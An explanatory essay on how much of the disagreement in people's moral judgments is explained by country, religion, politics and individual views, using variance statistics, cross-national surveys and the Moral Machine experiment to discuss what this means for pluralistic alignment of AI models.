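# What explains the variance in people's moral judgments, and why AI designers should care

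## What it means to explain variance in moral judgments

People disagree about what is right, partly along lines such as country, religion and political affiliation. Psychologists, sociologists and geneticists have tried to measure how much of the disagreement is associated with each of these. They usually report a percentage of "variance explained", a term with a precise meaning that readers easily misunderstand.

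These percentages matter to AI developers because the right way to handle moral disagreement depends on where it comes from. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns part of its behaviour from people who compare its answers and mark the better one. On moral topics, these raters do not all agree. The developer can average their verdicts, make the model adapt its answer to whoever is asking, or set some verdicts aside as careless. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits the model to an "average" preference and treats variation between people as noise. Averaging is sensible if the raters differed because some of them were tired or misread the question. It is much less sensible if two countries hold opposed views, since the average may describe neither.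 If each person has a settled opinion on each case that no demographic fact predicts, telling the model where a user lives will not help much, and the model would have to learn about the user in some other way.

### Cases, issues and values

A moral judgment is a person's verdict on whether an act, policy or choice is right, wrong or permissible. The verdict may concern a single case, such as whether a doctor did wrong by giving a dying patient a lethal dose the patient had asked for. It may also concern a whole class of acts, such as whether euthanasia is ever justifiable, and survey researchers call that kind of answer an attitude. Values are more general than either. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who developed a theory of ten basic personal values, writes that values "transcend specific actions and situations", while attitudes and norms usually refer to particular ones. Knowing that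 someone ranks tradition above independence does not settle what she will think of the doctor, because most cases involve several values at once and, on Schwartz's account, the trade-off among them guides the attitude.

In practice, according to the European Social Survey (2023), survey researchers usually measure values with sets of attitude questions about religion, morality, politics or work, partly because they have lacked a comprehensive theory of what values are. A finding that "values" differ between countries may therefore be based on answers to questions about specific issues, such as divorce.

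Verdicts on cases also differ in kind. Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, sorts them into four classes: evaluations (how bad was it?), norm judgments (is it permissible, forbidden, required?), judgments of moral wrongness, and judgments of blame. He excludes value judgments from his review, and he warns that because researchers measure such different things under one name, they cannot safely generalize from one study to the next. In an experiment by Linke that he describes, participants read about a theft of clothing worth $1,000, and the thief was their own mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Ratings of how bad the theft was changed with the closeness of the thief, but ratings of how morally wrong it was stayed constant. The relationship to the thief would therefore account for some of the variance in badness ratings and practically none in wrongness ratings.

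### Variance, R squared and reliability

Variance measures how far answers spread around their average. Suppose four people rate the wrongness of an act at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Their average is 5, their distances from it are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the variance is the average of the squared distances: (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Suppose also that the two lenient people live in one town and the two strict ones in another. The towns average 3 and 7. Anyone who guesses each person's rating from the town average misses by one point every time, so the average squared error is 1. The share of variance explained, which statisticians write R² ("R squared"), compares the two figures:

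R² = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (variance) = 1 − 1/5 = 0.80

Town explains 80% of the variance among these four people. This figure, R², measures how much knowing a variable improves predictions of the answers in a particular sample. Explaining variance in this sense doesn't show what causes the answers, since the towns might differ in religion, in wealth, or only in who agreed to answer. The other 20% is the residual, the variance that the measured variables don't explain. It is a mixture of stable individual views, unmeasured causes, and noise.

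When the variable is membership in a group, researchers often report the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

The intraclass correlation is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when everyone within each group agrees but the groups differ. It gets its name because it also equals the expected correlation between the answers of two random members of the same group.

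Reliability is the extent to which the same person gives the same answer to the same question a second time. As a share of variance,

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

Part of a person's answer to a moral question changes from day to day for no particular reason, and no fact about the person can predict that part. The reliability of people's answers therefore limits how high R² can be, and researchers can find that limit only by asking the same people the same questions twice.

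### A worked example

A study with many people, many cases and several countries permits a finer split. Each rating becomes a sum:

rating = overall average + case + country + country-by-case + person + person-by-case + noise

Each term is a departure from what the earlier terms predict. If the terms are independent, their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance. The numbers below are from an imaginary study in which people from many countries rate the same cases twice, and the total variance is 100.

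| Component | What it captures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Some acts strike nearly everyone as worse than others | 50 |
| Country | Some countries are stricter across all cases | 1 |
| Country-by-case | A country is stricter or more lenient on a particular case | 4 |
| Person | Some people are stricter than their compatriots across all cases | 8 |
| Person-by-case | A person departs from her own general pattern on a particular case, and does so again when the case comes back | 17 |
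| Noise | The same person rates the same case differently the second time | 20 |

Country appears in the table twice, as 1 and as 4, so it accounts for 5 of the 100 units of variance, or 5%. But half of the total is variance between cases, which exists because nearly everyone thinks, for example, that murder is worse than jumping a queue. To explain why people disagree about a given case, we can exclude that half, and country then accounts for 5 of the remaining 50 units, or 10%. Twenty of those 50 units are noise. Excluding them too leaves 30 units of stable disagreement, of which country accounts for 5, or about 17%. All three percentages are correct, and any of them could be reported as "the effect of country on morality".

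Researchers get a fourth figure if they average each person's ratings over a great many cases into one strictness score, as questionnaires tend to do. Averaging shrinks the country-by-case, person-by-case and noise terms towards zero. The country term stays at 1 and the person term at 8, so country's share is now 1/9, about 11%. The score also omits most of the differences between countries, because four fifths of the country variance lies in particular cases. Two countries can be equally strict on average while one is stricter about euthanasia and the other about tax evasion.

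The remaining rows matter at least as much to someone building an AI system. For a given case, the reliability of a single answer is 30/50, or 0.60, so a perfect account of everybody's stable views would explain only 60% of the variance in those answers. Country accounts for 10 of those 60 percentage points. General strictness accounts for 16 (8/50), and a handful of questions about other cases would reveal most of that. The largest part, 34 points (17/50), is the person-by-case interaction. Religion or politics may explain some of it, as when a Catholic differs from her compatriots on abortion but agrees with them about theft. Any part that no recorded fact explains can be learned only from a person's answers to that case or to cases much like it.

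Many studies cannot produce such a table. If each person rates each case only once, the analyst cannot separate the person-by-case interaction from the noise and sees only their total, 37. *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models* (2010) uses a formula common in psychology, a mean plus a participant effect, an item effect and noise, but warns that the "noise" can also contain an interaction between participant and item. A developer who treats all 37 units as error when training a model discards 17 units of settled opinion, while one who treats them all as opinion fits the model to 20 units of noise. The person component is also ambiguous, since someone who rates everything highly may be severe or may simply prefer the top end of the scale.

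### How a small share can go with a visible gap

Ten percent sounds negligible. In the invented study the variance between countries on a given case is 5 and the variance within countries is 45, so the intraclass correlation is 0.10. Take a country one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) above the international average and another country one standard deviation below it. The gap between them is 2 × √5, about 4.5. The standard deviation among people within a country is √45, about 6.7. So the two national averages stand 0.67 within-country standard deviations apart. For any intraclass correlation,

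gap in within-country standard deviations = 2 × √(intraclass correlation / (1 − intraclass correlation))

Psychologists call a difference in these units Cohen's d, and by convention they treat 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A gap of 0.67 would be easy to see on a chart, and it can mean that most people in one country condemn an act that most people in another accept. If ratings follow a bell curve in each country and the line between "permissible" and "wrong" falls midway between the two averages, about 63% of people in the stricter country condemn the act, compared with about 37% in the more lenient one.

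The same gap is a poor guide to individuals. A random person from the stricter country gives a higher rating than a random person from the more lenient one with probability Φ(0.67/√2), or about 68%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A system that guessed from nationality which of the two was stricter would be wrong about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predicting a person's rating from her country's average instead of the average of all countries cuts the average squared error by 10%, but the typical size of the error by only about 5%.

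Real survey answers show the same combination. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to compare groups on 22 variables, including moral attitudes, values and trust. Yemenis reported more trust in science than Americans did, with a d of 0.51 and a very small p-value, but their answers overlapped by 80%. Even a "large" d of 0.80 leaves an overlap of 69%. Across all the comparisons, by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination, the average overlap exceeded 90%. The widest gap in trust in science was between India and Libya, with a d of 1.60 and an overlap of 42%, and both countries still averaged above the midpoint of the scale. These examples measure trust in science, but the arithmetic is the same for any rating, including moral judgments.

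### Reading individuals off group averages

The ecological fallacy is assuming that a relation between group averages also holds among individuals. The relation among individuals can be far weaker or have the opposite direction.

The sociologist Robinson demonstrated this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Across nine regions, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents correlated at 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. For foreign birth, the two correlations had opposite signs. Regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619), although immigrants themselves were somewhat more likely than natives to be illiterate (0.118). Presumably many immigrants had settled where schooling was better. Robinson explained that the regional and individual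 correlations can differ because a region's percentages determine how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both. The correlation between the percentages of Black and illiterate residents also depended on the choice of areas, falling from 0.946 across the nine regions to 0.773 across the 48 states.

Comparisons between nations can also mislead us about individuals. *Mind the level* (Kuppens and Pollet, 2014) reanalyzed data that Oishi and Diener had used to compare countries. More religious countries had lower average life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.50, whereas meta-analyses of individuals find that more religious people tend to be more satisfied. Richer countries had a lower average sense of meaning in life, but in a model that included both national wealth and personal income, people with higher incomes reported more meaning. So if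 religious nations condemn divorce more than secular ones, religious individuals may well condemn it more than secular individuals, but the national figures don't establish that.

Data on individuals alone are not enough either. S. V. Subramanian and his co-authors reanalysed Robinson's census data and, according to Harvard Medical School, concluded that one has to consider both the individual and the context. A devout person in a devout country may judge differently from an equally devout person in a secular one. A study can detect this difference only if its model includes both the person and the country.

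### Why the shares do not add up

Predictors often overlap in the variance they explain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that religion alone explains 8% of the variance in answers to a question about abortion and political side alone explains 9%. Together they might explain 12% rather than 17%, because religious people are more often conservative. Religion then adds 3 points to what politics already explains, politics adds 4 to what religion explains, and the other 5 are shared, with no way to divide them using the data alone. One paper could report that religion explains 8% and another that it explains 3%, and both could be describing the same people correctly. Kuppens and Pollet found a severe case of this overlap in the World Values Survey. People in religious countries reported thinking more often about the meaning and purpose of life, but 87% of that relation disappeared once the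 analysis included how religious each person was.

The shares also depend on who is sampled. If the imaginary study had recruited only university students, and students varied half as much as the general public in their stable individual views, the person and person-by-case components would together fall from 25 to 12.5. Country's component would stay at 5, but its share of the disagreement about a given case would rise from 10% to 13% (5/37.5). Recruiting only from neighbouring countries would probably lower that share.

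The choice of items has just as much influence. If all the cases were about equally grave and the case component dropped from 50 to 10, country's share of the total would rise from 5% to 8% (5/60) without anyone changing their opinion about any case. The country-by-case component will be larger if the questions are ones on which national traditions diverge, and may be small if they are about theft.

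For these reasons, a percentage from a survey of 60 countries, one from a twin study (which compares identical with fraternal twins, usually within one country) and one from an experiment with repeated ratings are shares of different totals. It would be a mistake to rank the sources of moral disagreement by comparing them.

### Three aims for a model that faces disagreement

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent or respond to differing human values instead of one averaged preference. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it that a designer might want.

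In Overton pluralism, a model responds to a contested question by presenting all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. In steerable pluralism, the designer or user names a value, a school of thought or a group, and the model answers in a way that is faithful to it. In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as a given population does. If 70% of the population call an act wrong, the model calls it wrong in about 70% of its responses.

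Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply three tests of pluralism to one question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The test for Overton pluralism checks whether the model's answer covers the positions people hold (expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access). For steerability, an evaluator tells the model to prioritize people with limited mobility and checks whether its answer does so coherently. The distributional test compares the model's prediction of how many people hold each position with the real shares, say 50%, 30% and 20%. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

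Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with each aim. A poorly chosen range of reasonable answers produces false balance. Steering by a broad attribute, such as nationality, risks stereotyping the people who share it. Matching frequencies requires a population to match, and a chatbot with users everywhere has no obvious one. It also means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the designer first restricts the range of answers.

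Wu and Bodhwani add that each aim is incomplete until the designer specifies whose views count, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. In their hypothetical example, two groups are equally large, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts 50% overall but is wrong about both groups. Checking only the total would be a mistake similar to Robinson's fallacy.

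Researchers disagree about whether fitting a model to one user is a kind of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate aim, arguing that predicting one person's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. The label matters less than how much more variance a model can explain when it is steered by a person's own views rather than by their group. In the invented study, a model that knows only a user's country can explain at most 10% of the variance in answers to a given case, whereas one that knew each user's stable views could explain 60%.

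Noise also complicates the aim of matching the distribution of people's judgments. In that study, single answers to a given case have a variance of 50, of which 20 comes from people departing from their own usual views. A model that matched the frequencies of those answers exactly would reproduce this inconsistency along with the disagreement between people, so its output would look more divided than the population is.

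## Value surveys across countries

*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examined how much values vary between countries and how far people within a country share them. It used three datasets, each of which measures values differently. In the Schwartz Value Survey, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries rated the importance of values as guiding principles in life. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries read short descriptions of imaginary people and said how similar they were to each one. The World Values Survey covered 84,887 people from representative samples in 62 countries.

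Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and they concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. People nearly everywhere agreed that values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) reported in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that country explained on average only 2–12% of the variance between individuals. At those levels, a country one standard deviation above the international average differs from a country one standard deviation below it by 0.29 to 0.74 within-country standard deviations.

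Conformity was the only value that looked like a good measure of culture, in the sense of a system of meanings that people in a society share. In Schwartz's theory, conformity means holding back from acts that might upset others or break social expectations.

Two of the three datasets might understate national differences. One sampled students and teachers, who are an educated group in any country, and the other covered European countries, which are fairly similar to one another. The World Values Survey samples have neither limitation.

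In 2014 Schwartz argued that a society's culture can be strong even when the intraclass correlation is low, because culture is not the same thing as the values that citizens share. He treats culture as a normative system outside the individual, which underlies a society's institutions and puts pressure on everyone who lives with them. People respond to that pressure differently because their temperaments and experiences differ. But Schwartz measures a society's culture by averaging its members' values, so his evidence about the external system comes from individuals' answers. The distinction is still useful to AI developers. A model needs information about a Korean user's own values to predict what she thinks, and about the norms she lives under to advise her on how her employer will react.

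### Verdicts on particular acts

The political scientists Inglehart and Welzel seem to contradict this, arguing in 2010 that differences between countries "dwarf" those within societies. But they compared countries on two dimensions that depend partly on answers about homosexuality and abortion, and countries disagree about these much more than about whether kindness or independence matters.

World Values Survey interviewers have long asked whether homosexuality, abortion, divorce, taking a bribe, cheating on taxes and other acts can ever be justified. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports on a newer survey with similar questions. Between January and May 2025, Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 adults whether nine behaviours were morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue.

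Pew's percentages are enough to calculate how much of the disagreement lies between countries. If a fraction p of a country's adults condemn an act, the variance of their yes-or-no verdicts is p(1 − p). Let m be the average of p across countries, with each country counted equally. Then

between-country share = 1 − (average of p(1 − p)) / (m(1 − m))

For homosexuality, m is 0.351, so the total variance, m(1 − m), is 0.228. The average variance within countries is 0.153, so differences between countries account for 1 − 0.153/0.228, or 33%, of the total.

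| Behaviour | Lowest % calling it unacceptable | Highest % | Average % | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 5 (Germany, Sweden) | 96 (Nigeria) | 35 | 33% |
| Abortion | 5 (Sweden) | 93 (Indonesia) | 41 | 26% |
| Drinking alcohol | 7 (Australia, Sweden) | 83 (Indonesia) | 30 | 20% |
| Using marijuana | 19 (Canada) | 91 (Indonesia) | 53 | 17% |
| Divorce | 4 (Sweden) | 65 (India) | 19 | 16% |
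| Using contraceptives | 1 (Sweden) | 48 (India) | 14 | 15% |
| Gambling | 27 (Canada) | 89 (Indonesia) | 51 | 14% |
| Viewing pornography (24 countries) | 20 (Japan) | 85 (Indonesia, Nigeria) | 51 | 12% |
| Extramarital affairs | 53 (France) | 92 (Indonesia, Turkey) | 75 | 6% |

Suppose a model has to predict whether a respondent condemns homosexuality, and she is equally likely to come from any of the 25 countries. Without any information about her, its best prediction is always "no", which is right 65% of the time. If it is given her country and predicts the majority view there, it is right 78% of the time. For affairs, knowing the country doesn't improve accuracy, because most people in every country condemn them. The best prediction is always "yes", which is right 75% of the time.

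People can still disagree widely about an issue when differences between countries explain little of the variance. The French are almost evenly divided on affairs, 53% to 47%, so a model can infer very little about a user's view from the fact that she is French. Contraception is closer to consensus. Few people in most countries object to it, but nearly half do in India and Nigeria, which account for much of the variance between countries.

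These shares also depend on Pew's answer options. In Australia, 25% of adults said gambling was morally acceptable and 43% said it was not a moral issue, and the table combines both groups as people who do not condemn it. A graded scale would probably give somewhat different shares. The 33% for homosexuality and the 2–12% for abstract values come from different sets of countries and different scales, so we can't attribute the difference between them to the type of question alone.

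Hanel and colleagues describe earlier research in which Turkish people valued equality in the abstract as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality, one application of that value, less strongly. Correlations between the two attitudes within each country are a better comparison because they hold the country constant. The correlation was slightly negative in Turkey but positive in most other European countries.

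Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list situations in which particular values mattered. Their examples differed between the countries in several meaningful ways, but also varied a lot within each country. In a second study with 677 participants, people could match examples to the right values even when the examples came only from another country. So people can understand a value in the same way but habitually apply it to different things. A developer who tells a model only that a population "values equality" leaves out much of what the model needs to predict that population's judgments.

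### Whether countries are moving apart

Countries' values have on balance diverged. World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022 cover 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part at least twice. National averages tended to spread further apart over time on 27 of 40 questions asked in every wave. They diverged most on seven questions: the justifiability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and the importance of obedience in children. The questions about bribery and tax cheating were not among these seven.

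Those seven questions all concern what political scientists call emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable divorce is rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. Increasing wealth did not have the same effect everywhere. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, while acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

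The standard deviation of national averages on homosexuality rose by 141% between the first survey wave and the last, which means the variance between countries grew almost sixfold (2.41² = 5.8). The spread of opinion within countries showed no general trend over the period, so nationality probably explains a larger share of disagreement about homosexuality than it did in the 1980s.

The 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s had more distinctive values in the later two decades than in the 1990s. This suggests that the divergence is not just a result of the survey adding more varied countries over time. There was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s, so most of the divergence may have happened by the 2000s.

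Recent trends on single issues are mixed. Pew Research Center asked about several of the same behaviours in 2013, and in half of the 22 countries it surveyed both times, fewer people now call divorce wrong. That share fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya, which brought Kenyans closer to Europeans, but rose from 53% to 65% in India.

Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, have become more alike. In the World Values Survey data, the standardized association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, used European data from 1990 to 2014 and found that cultures diverged alongside the continent's new geopolitical division after the fall of communism, most clearly in emancipative values. A model that learned national differences from old surveys could be wrong about both how large they are and which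 countries they separate.

### The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations are broad concerns, such as care or loyalty, that psychologists have proposed as the basis of moral judgment in every culture. The first questionnaire to measure them covered five foundations and was tested mainly on Western, English-speaking people. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations, introduced a second version developed with data from 25 populations. It has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality (people receive the same) and proportionality (people receive what they have earned). Respondents read six statements for each foundation and rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale.

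The main cross-national study had 3,902 participants in 19 nations, about 205 in each. Based on the published means and standard deviations, differences between nations account for about 10% of the variance in scores for equality, 14% for care and for proportionality, 17% for authority, 18% for loyalty and 30% for purity. The purity statements cover topics such as chastity, virginity before marriage and foul language. Average purity scores ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. Because each score averages six answers, the between-nation percentages are probably higher than they would be for single statements.

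Purity and equality also related very differently to religion and politics. Atari and colleagues predicted people's position on a ten-point left–right scale from all six scores. With the other scores held constant, each extra point on equality went with a position 0.57 points further left, and each extra point on authority with one 0.55 points further right. Higher care scores also went with positions further left (0.25), while higher scores on proportionality (0.30), loyalty (0.24) and purity (0.13) went with positions further right. In a similar model of how religious people were, purity was by far the strongest positive predictor, while higher proportionality and care scores predicted being less religious.

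The negative coefficient for care comes from comparing people who have the same scores on the other five foundations. Without that adjustment, Muslims (4.18) and Christians (4.03) had higher average care scores than people with no religion (3.72).

These models allow average ideology or religiosity to differ between nations, but they fit a single slope for each foundation, so they can't show whether equality is as much a left-wing concern in Kenya as in France. Evidence suggests that the relationships between the foundations also vary by country. In American samples, people's care and equality scores form one cluster, and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality form another. Atari and colleagues found this pattern in Ireland and New Zealand, a different pair of clusters in Peru, and a single cluster in the other 16 nations. Equality and proportionality had a correlation of 0.47 in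 the United Arab Emirates and −0.04 in Belgium. If an AI model has learned from American data that people who care strongly about equality tend not to stress loyalty or purity, it may make the same inference in countries where it is false.

### When the same question measures different things

A gap between two national averages may come from the questionnaire. Researchers call an item non-invariant if people with the same underlying concern answer it differently depending on where they live. For example, an Argentine and an Egyptian who care equally about purity could respond differently to the statement that the body should be treated like a temple, because the phrase sounds religious in one language and suggests healthy eating in the other. If the wording raises answers to three of the six purity items by one point in one country, that country's average rises by half a point although nobody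 there cares more about purity. A shift in the opposite direction could hide a real difference.

Researchers usually check whether a survey's items group together in the same way in every country, whether each item is equally closely tied to the underlying concern, and whether people with the same level of concern give the same average answer. Comparing national averages requires all three. The Schwartz scale in the European Social Survey meets the first two conditions across countries, but the third only within some groups of countries. The short form of the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire failed Iurino and Saucier's (2020) test across 27 countries.

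For the new version, Atari and colleagues used a method that accepts non-invariance in up to 25% of parameters. The proportion of item baselines that differed between countries was 5% for care, just under 25% for loyalty, and 39.5% for purity. They advise caution in comparing national averages on purity, which has the largest apparent national differences but the least comparable averages.

The irregular purity items don't fully explain the purity gap between countries. Argentina and Chile, where these items are most irregular, are both at the low end of the scale, and leaving them out only reduces the between-nation share of variance from about 30% to 29%. Only very large distortions could explain the 1.68-point gap between Ireland and Egypt. But the 30% for purity is less certain than the 14% for care.

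Response style can also distort comparisons between countries. Some people agree with most statements or choose the ends of a scale, while others stay near the middle, and these habits can be more common in some countries than in others. Japan had the lowest average of the 19 nations on five of the six foundations. Japanese respondents may be less concerned about those five foundations, or they may be reluctant to say that a statement describes them "extremely well". Either would produce the same scores. Without Japan, the share of variance in care scores that lies between nations drops from 14% to about 7%.

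For the Schwartz scale, GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends a correction called centring, which subtracts a person's average answer from each of her scores. Applying it to the moral foundations averages changes the picture considerably:

| Nation | Purity, raw | Average of all six foundations | Purity, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.63 | 2.73 | −0.10 |
| New Zealand | 2.58 | 3.22 | −0.64 |
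| Egypt | 4.19 | 4.18 | +0.01 |

Japan resembles New Zealand on raw scores but is much closer to Egypt on centred scores, because purity ranks about as high among Japanese concerns as among Egyptian ones. Neither version is simply correct, because centring removes a habit of giving high or low ratings but would also remove a real difference if Egyptians feel more strongly about all six concerns.

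Differences in how readily people agree with any statement would also move all six scores up or down together, which could produce the single cluster of foundations in 16 nations. All 36 statements are worded so that agreement means more concern, so the questionnaire has no built-in check for this.

Some distortions make countries look more similar than they are. People may rate themselves by comparison with their compatriots, so that someone of average obedience in a very obedient country gives herself a middling score. If everyone did this, national averages would converge on the middle of the scale. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this reference-group effect and for response style, and ruled out both as explanations of the consensus they found. Random error also hides national differences, because it adds to the variance within countries. Across 67 questions from the European Social Survey,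 only about 65% of the variance in answers reflected the opinions researchers wanted to measure. With that much error, if country explained 12% of the variance in answers, it would explain about 18% of the variance in the opinions themselves.

Small differences in wording can affect survey answers. In the United States, Pew Research Center offered the answer "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable", so part of any gap between Americans and people in other countries could come from this difference in wording.

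### Nation as a stand-in for culture

Researchers compare nations partly because surveys sample by nation. *Community Collectivism*, an article on how to define culture, cites Hofstede and Bond's defence of the practice, which is that distinctions between cultures are useful only for comparing nations. It also describes the rival view that people share culture at a level below the nation. Language, religion and region all cross borders, and any of them might cause a difference that researchers attribute to nationality. In the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars, for instance, countries fell into a few large clusters.

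Language, for example, can affect survey scores through both culture and the questionnaire. The Belgian, French and Swiss participants in the moral foundations study all answered in French. Their averages were nearly identical on equality (3.20, 3.23 and 3.27) and close on purity (3.01, 3.09 and 2.95). French speakers may have similar moral concerns, or the shared language may simply have made the items work in the same way. The Belgian averages cover only people who answered in French, although most Belgians speak Dutch. Participants in Ireland and Nigeria both answered in English, but their purity averages were far apart, at 2.51 and 3.80.

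Religion is harder to separate from nation. Muslims in the study averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Atari and colleagues report an effect size of 0.46 for these differences, though the published averages and standard deviations imply that religious affiliation accounts for closer to 30% of the variance. They also conclude that moral values differ more between religions than between nations, citing a model in which the standard deviation was 2.16 between religious groups and 0.36 between nations. But that model appears to predict how religious people are from their moral scores, so these figures would describe differences in religiosity, not in moral values. A large difference in religiosity between the groups is expected, since people without a religion are much less religious than Christians and Muslims.

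The sample could hardly have settled the question anyway, because about five in six of its Muslim participants lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, where nearly all participants were Muslim.

Pew's figures allow a cleaner comparison because they cover people of the same religion in very different countries. Among Muslims, 93% in Indonesia call abortion morally wrong, compared with a third in Israel. Among Christians, the figure ranges from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain within Europe, and is a majority in the United States and the African and Latin American countries. People without a religion also differ by country. Most of them in Brazil and South Africa say abortion is wrong, compared with about one in ten or fewer in Europe. Within a country, people of different denominations can disagree on one issue and not on another. Pew found that Canadian Catholics and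 Protestants were almost equally likely to call divorce wrong (15% and 16%), whereas 59% of American Protestants but only 34% of American Catholics called homosexuality wrong. A model that adjusted its predictions for religion in the same way in every country, or for every issue, would often be wrong.

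## Moral dilemma experiments across countries

In a dilemma experiment, everyone judges cases that the researcher has specified. The researcher can change one feature at a time, such as a victim's age, and see how much the verdicts change. When a survey asks whether divorce is acceptable, respondents have to think of their own examples, which may differ between countries.

### The Moral Machine

The largest such experiment is a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched in June 2016 and described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors decide whether a self-driving car whose brakes have failed should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. By the end of 2017, people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million of these decisions.

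Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two set humans against pets, two set a larger group against a smaller one, and eight contrasted the groups by age, gender, fitness or social status, with two for each. The remaining dilemma was entirely random. In every dilemma the software also randomized which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was inside the car or crossing the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, for a total of nine factors. Because legality was randomized, old pedestrians were no more likely than young ones to be jaywalking, so a preference for sparing the young can't be explained by a preference for sparing people who obey the law.

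For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect. This is the probability that users spare a group with some feature, minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else that varied. For youth the effect was 0.49, which does not mean that 49% of people favour the young. A younger group always faced an older one and users had to spare one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If p is the probability of sparing the younger group,

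p − (1 − p) = 0.49, so p = 0.745

Users spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%, a difference of 0.49. In these dilemmas, the groups' relative age explains 0.49², or 24%, of the variance in which group users spared. The other 76% includes reactions to the other features and disagreement between users. Users also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and saving more lives. They only slightly preferred letting the car stay on course, choosing that option 53% of the time, a difference of 0.06.

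The size of an effect depends on which dilemmas users see. Awad and colleagues expected effects like the 0.49 to shrink by about half if they added dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as two groups of the same age, even if nobody's opinion about the young changed.

### What the country clusters measure

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 users, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories France has governed. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern, where users also had an unusually strong preference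 for sparing women.

Countries where people answer surveys more like Americans also tend to judge the dilemmas more like Americans. For 72 countries, Awad and colleagues measured how far each country's nine effects were from those of the United States, and compared this with its cultural distance from the United States according to the World Values Survey. The two distances had a rank correlation of 0.49. As with Robinson's census regions, the same relation need not hold among individuals.

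Neither the clusters nor the correlation shows how much of the disagreement lies between countries. Before clustering, Awad and colleagues standardized each effect by subtracting its average across countries and dividing by its standard deviation across countries. If every country had been ten times closer to the average, the standardized scores and the clusters would have been the same. The calculation also leaves out the spread of opinion within each country.

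Suppose users in one country spare the younger group 70% of the time and users in another do so 80% of the time. A clustering algorithm could easily put the two countries in different clusters. But the variance between the countries is 0.05², or 0.0025, while the total variance of the choices is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Country would therefore explain just over 1% of the variance.

### Weak demographic effects

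After a session, 492,921 users filled in an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues found that none of these six characteristics had a sizable effect on any of the nine preferences, and none reversed a preference. For instance, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more.

The article is unclear about how small these effects are. In the text, men are "0.06% less inclined" to spare women, and people one standard deviation more religious are 0.09% more inclined to spare humans over pets. In their accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues gave the first figure as "0.06 percentage point" and the second as 0.09 with no unit. But the regressions predict a variable that is 1 if the user chose the generally preferred option and 0 otherwise, so a coefficient of 0.06 means a difference of 6 percentage points, a hundred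 times larger than 0.06%.

A rough calculation supports this reading. The survey-takers made about a million choices between male and female groups, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points for the difference between men and women. A true difference of 0.06 percentage points would be smaller than that, and Awad and colleagues could hardly have listed it among their most notable results.

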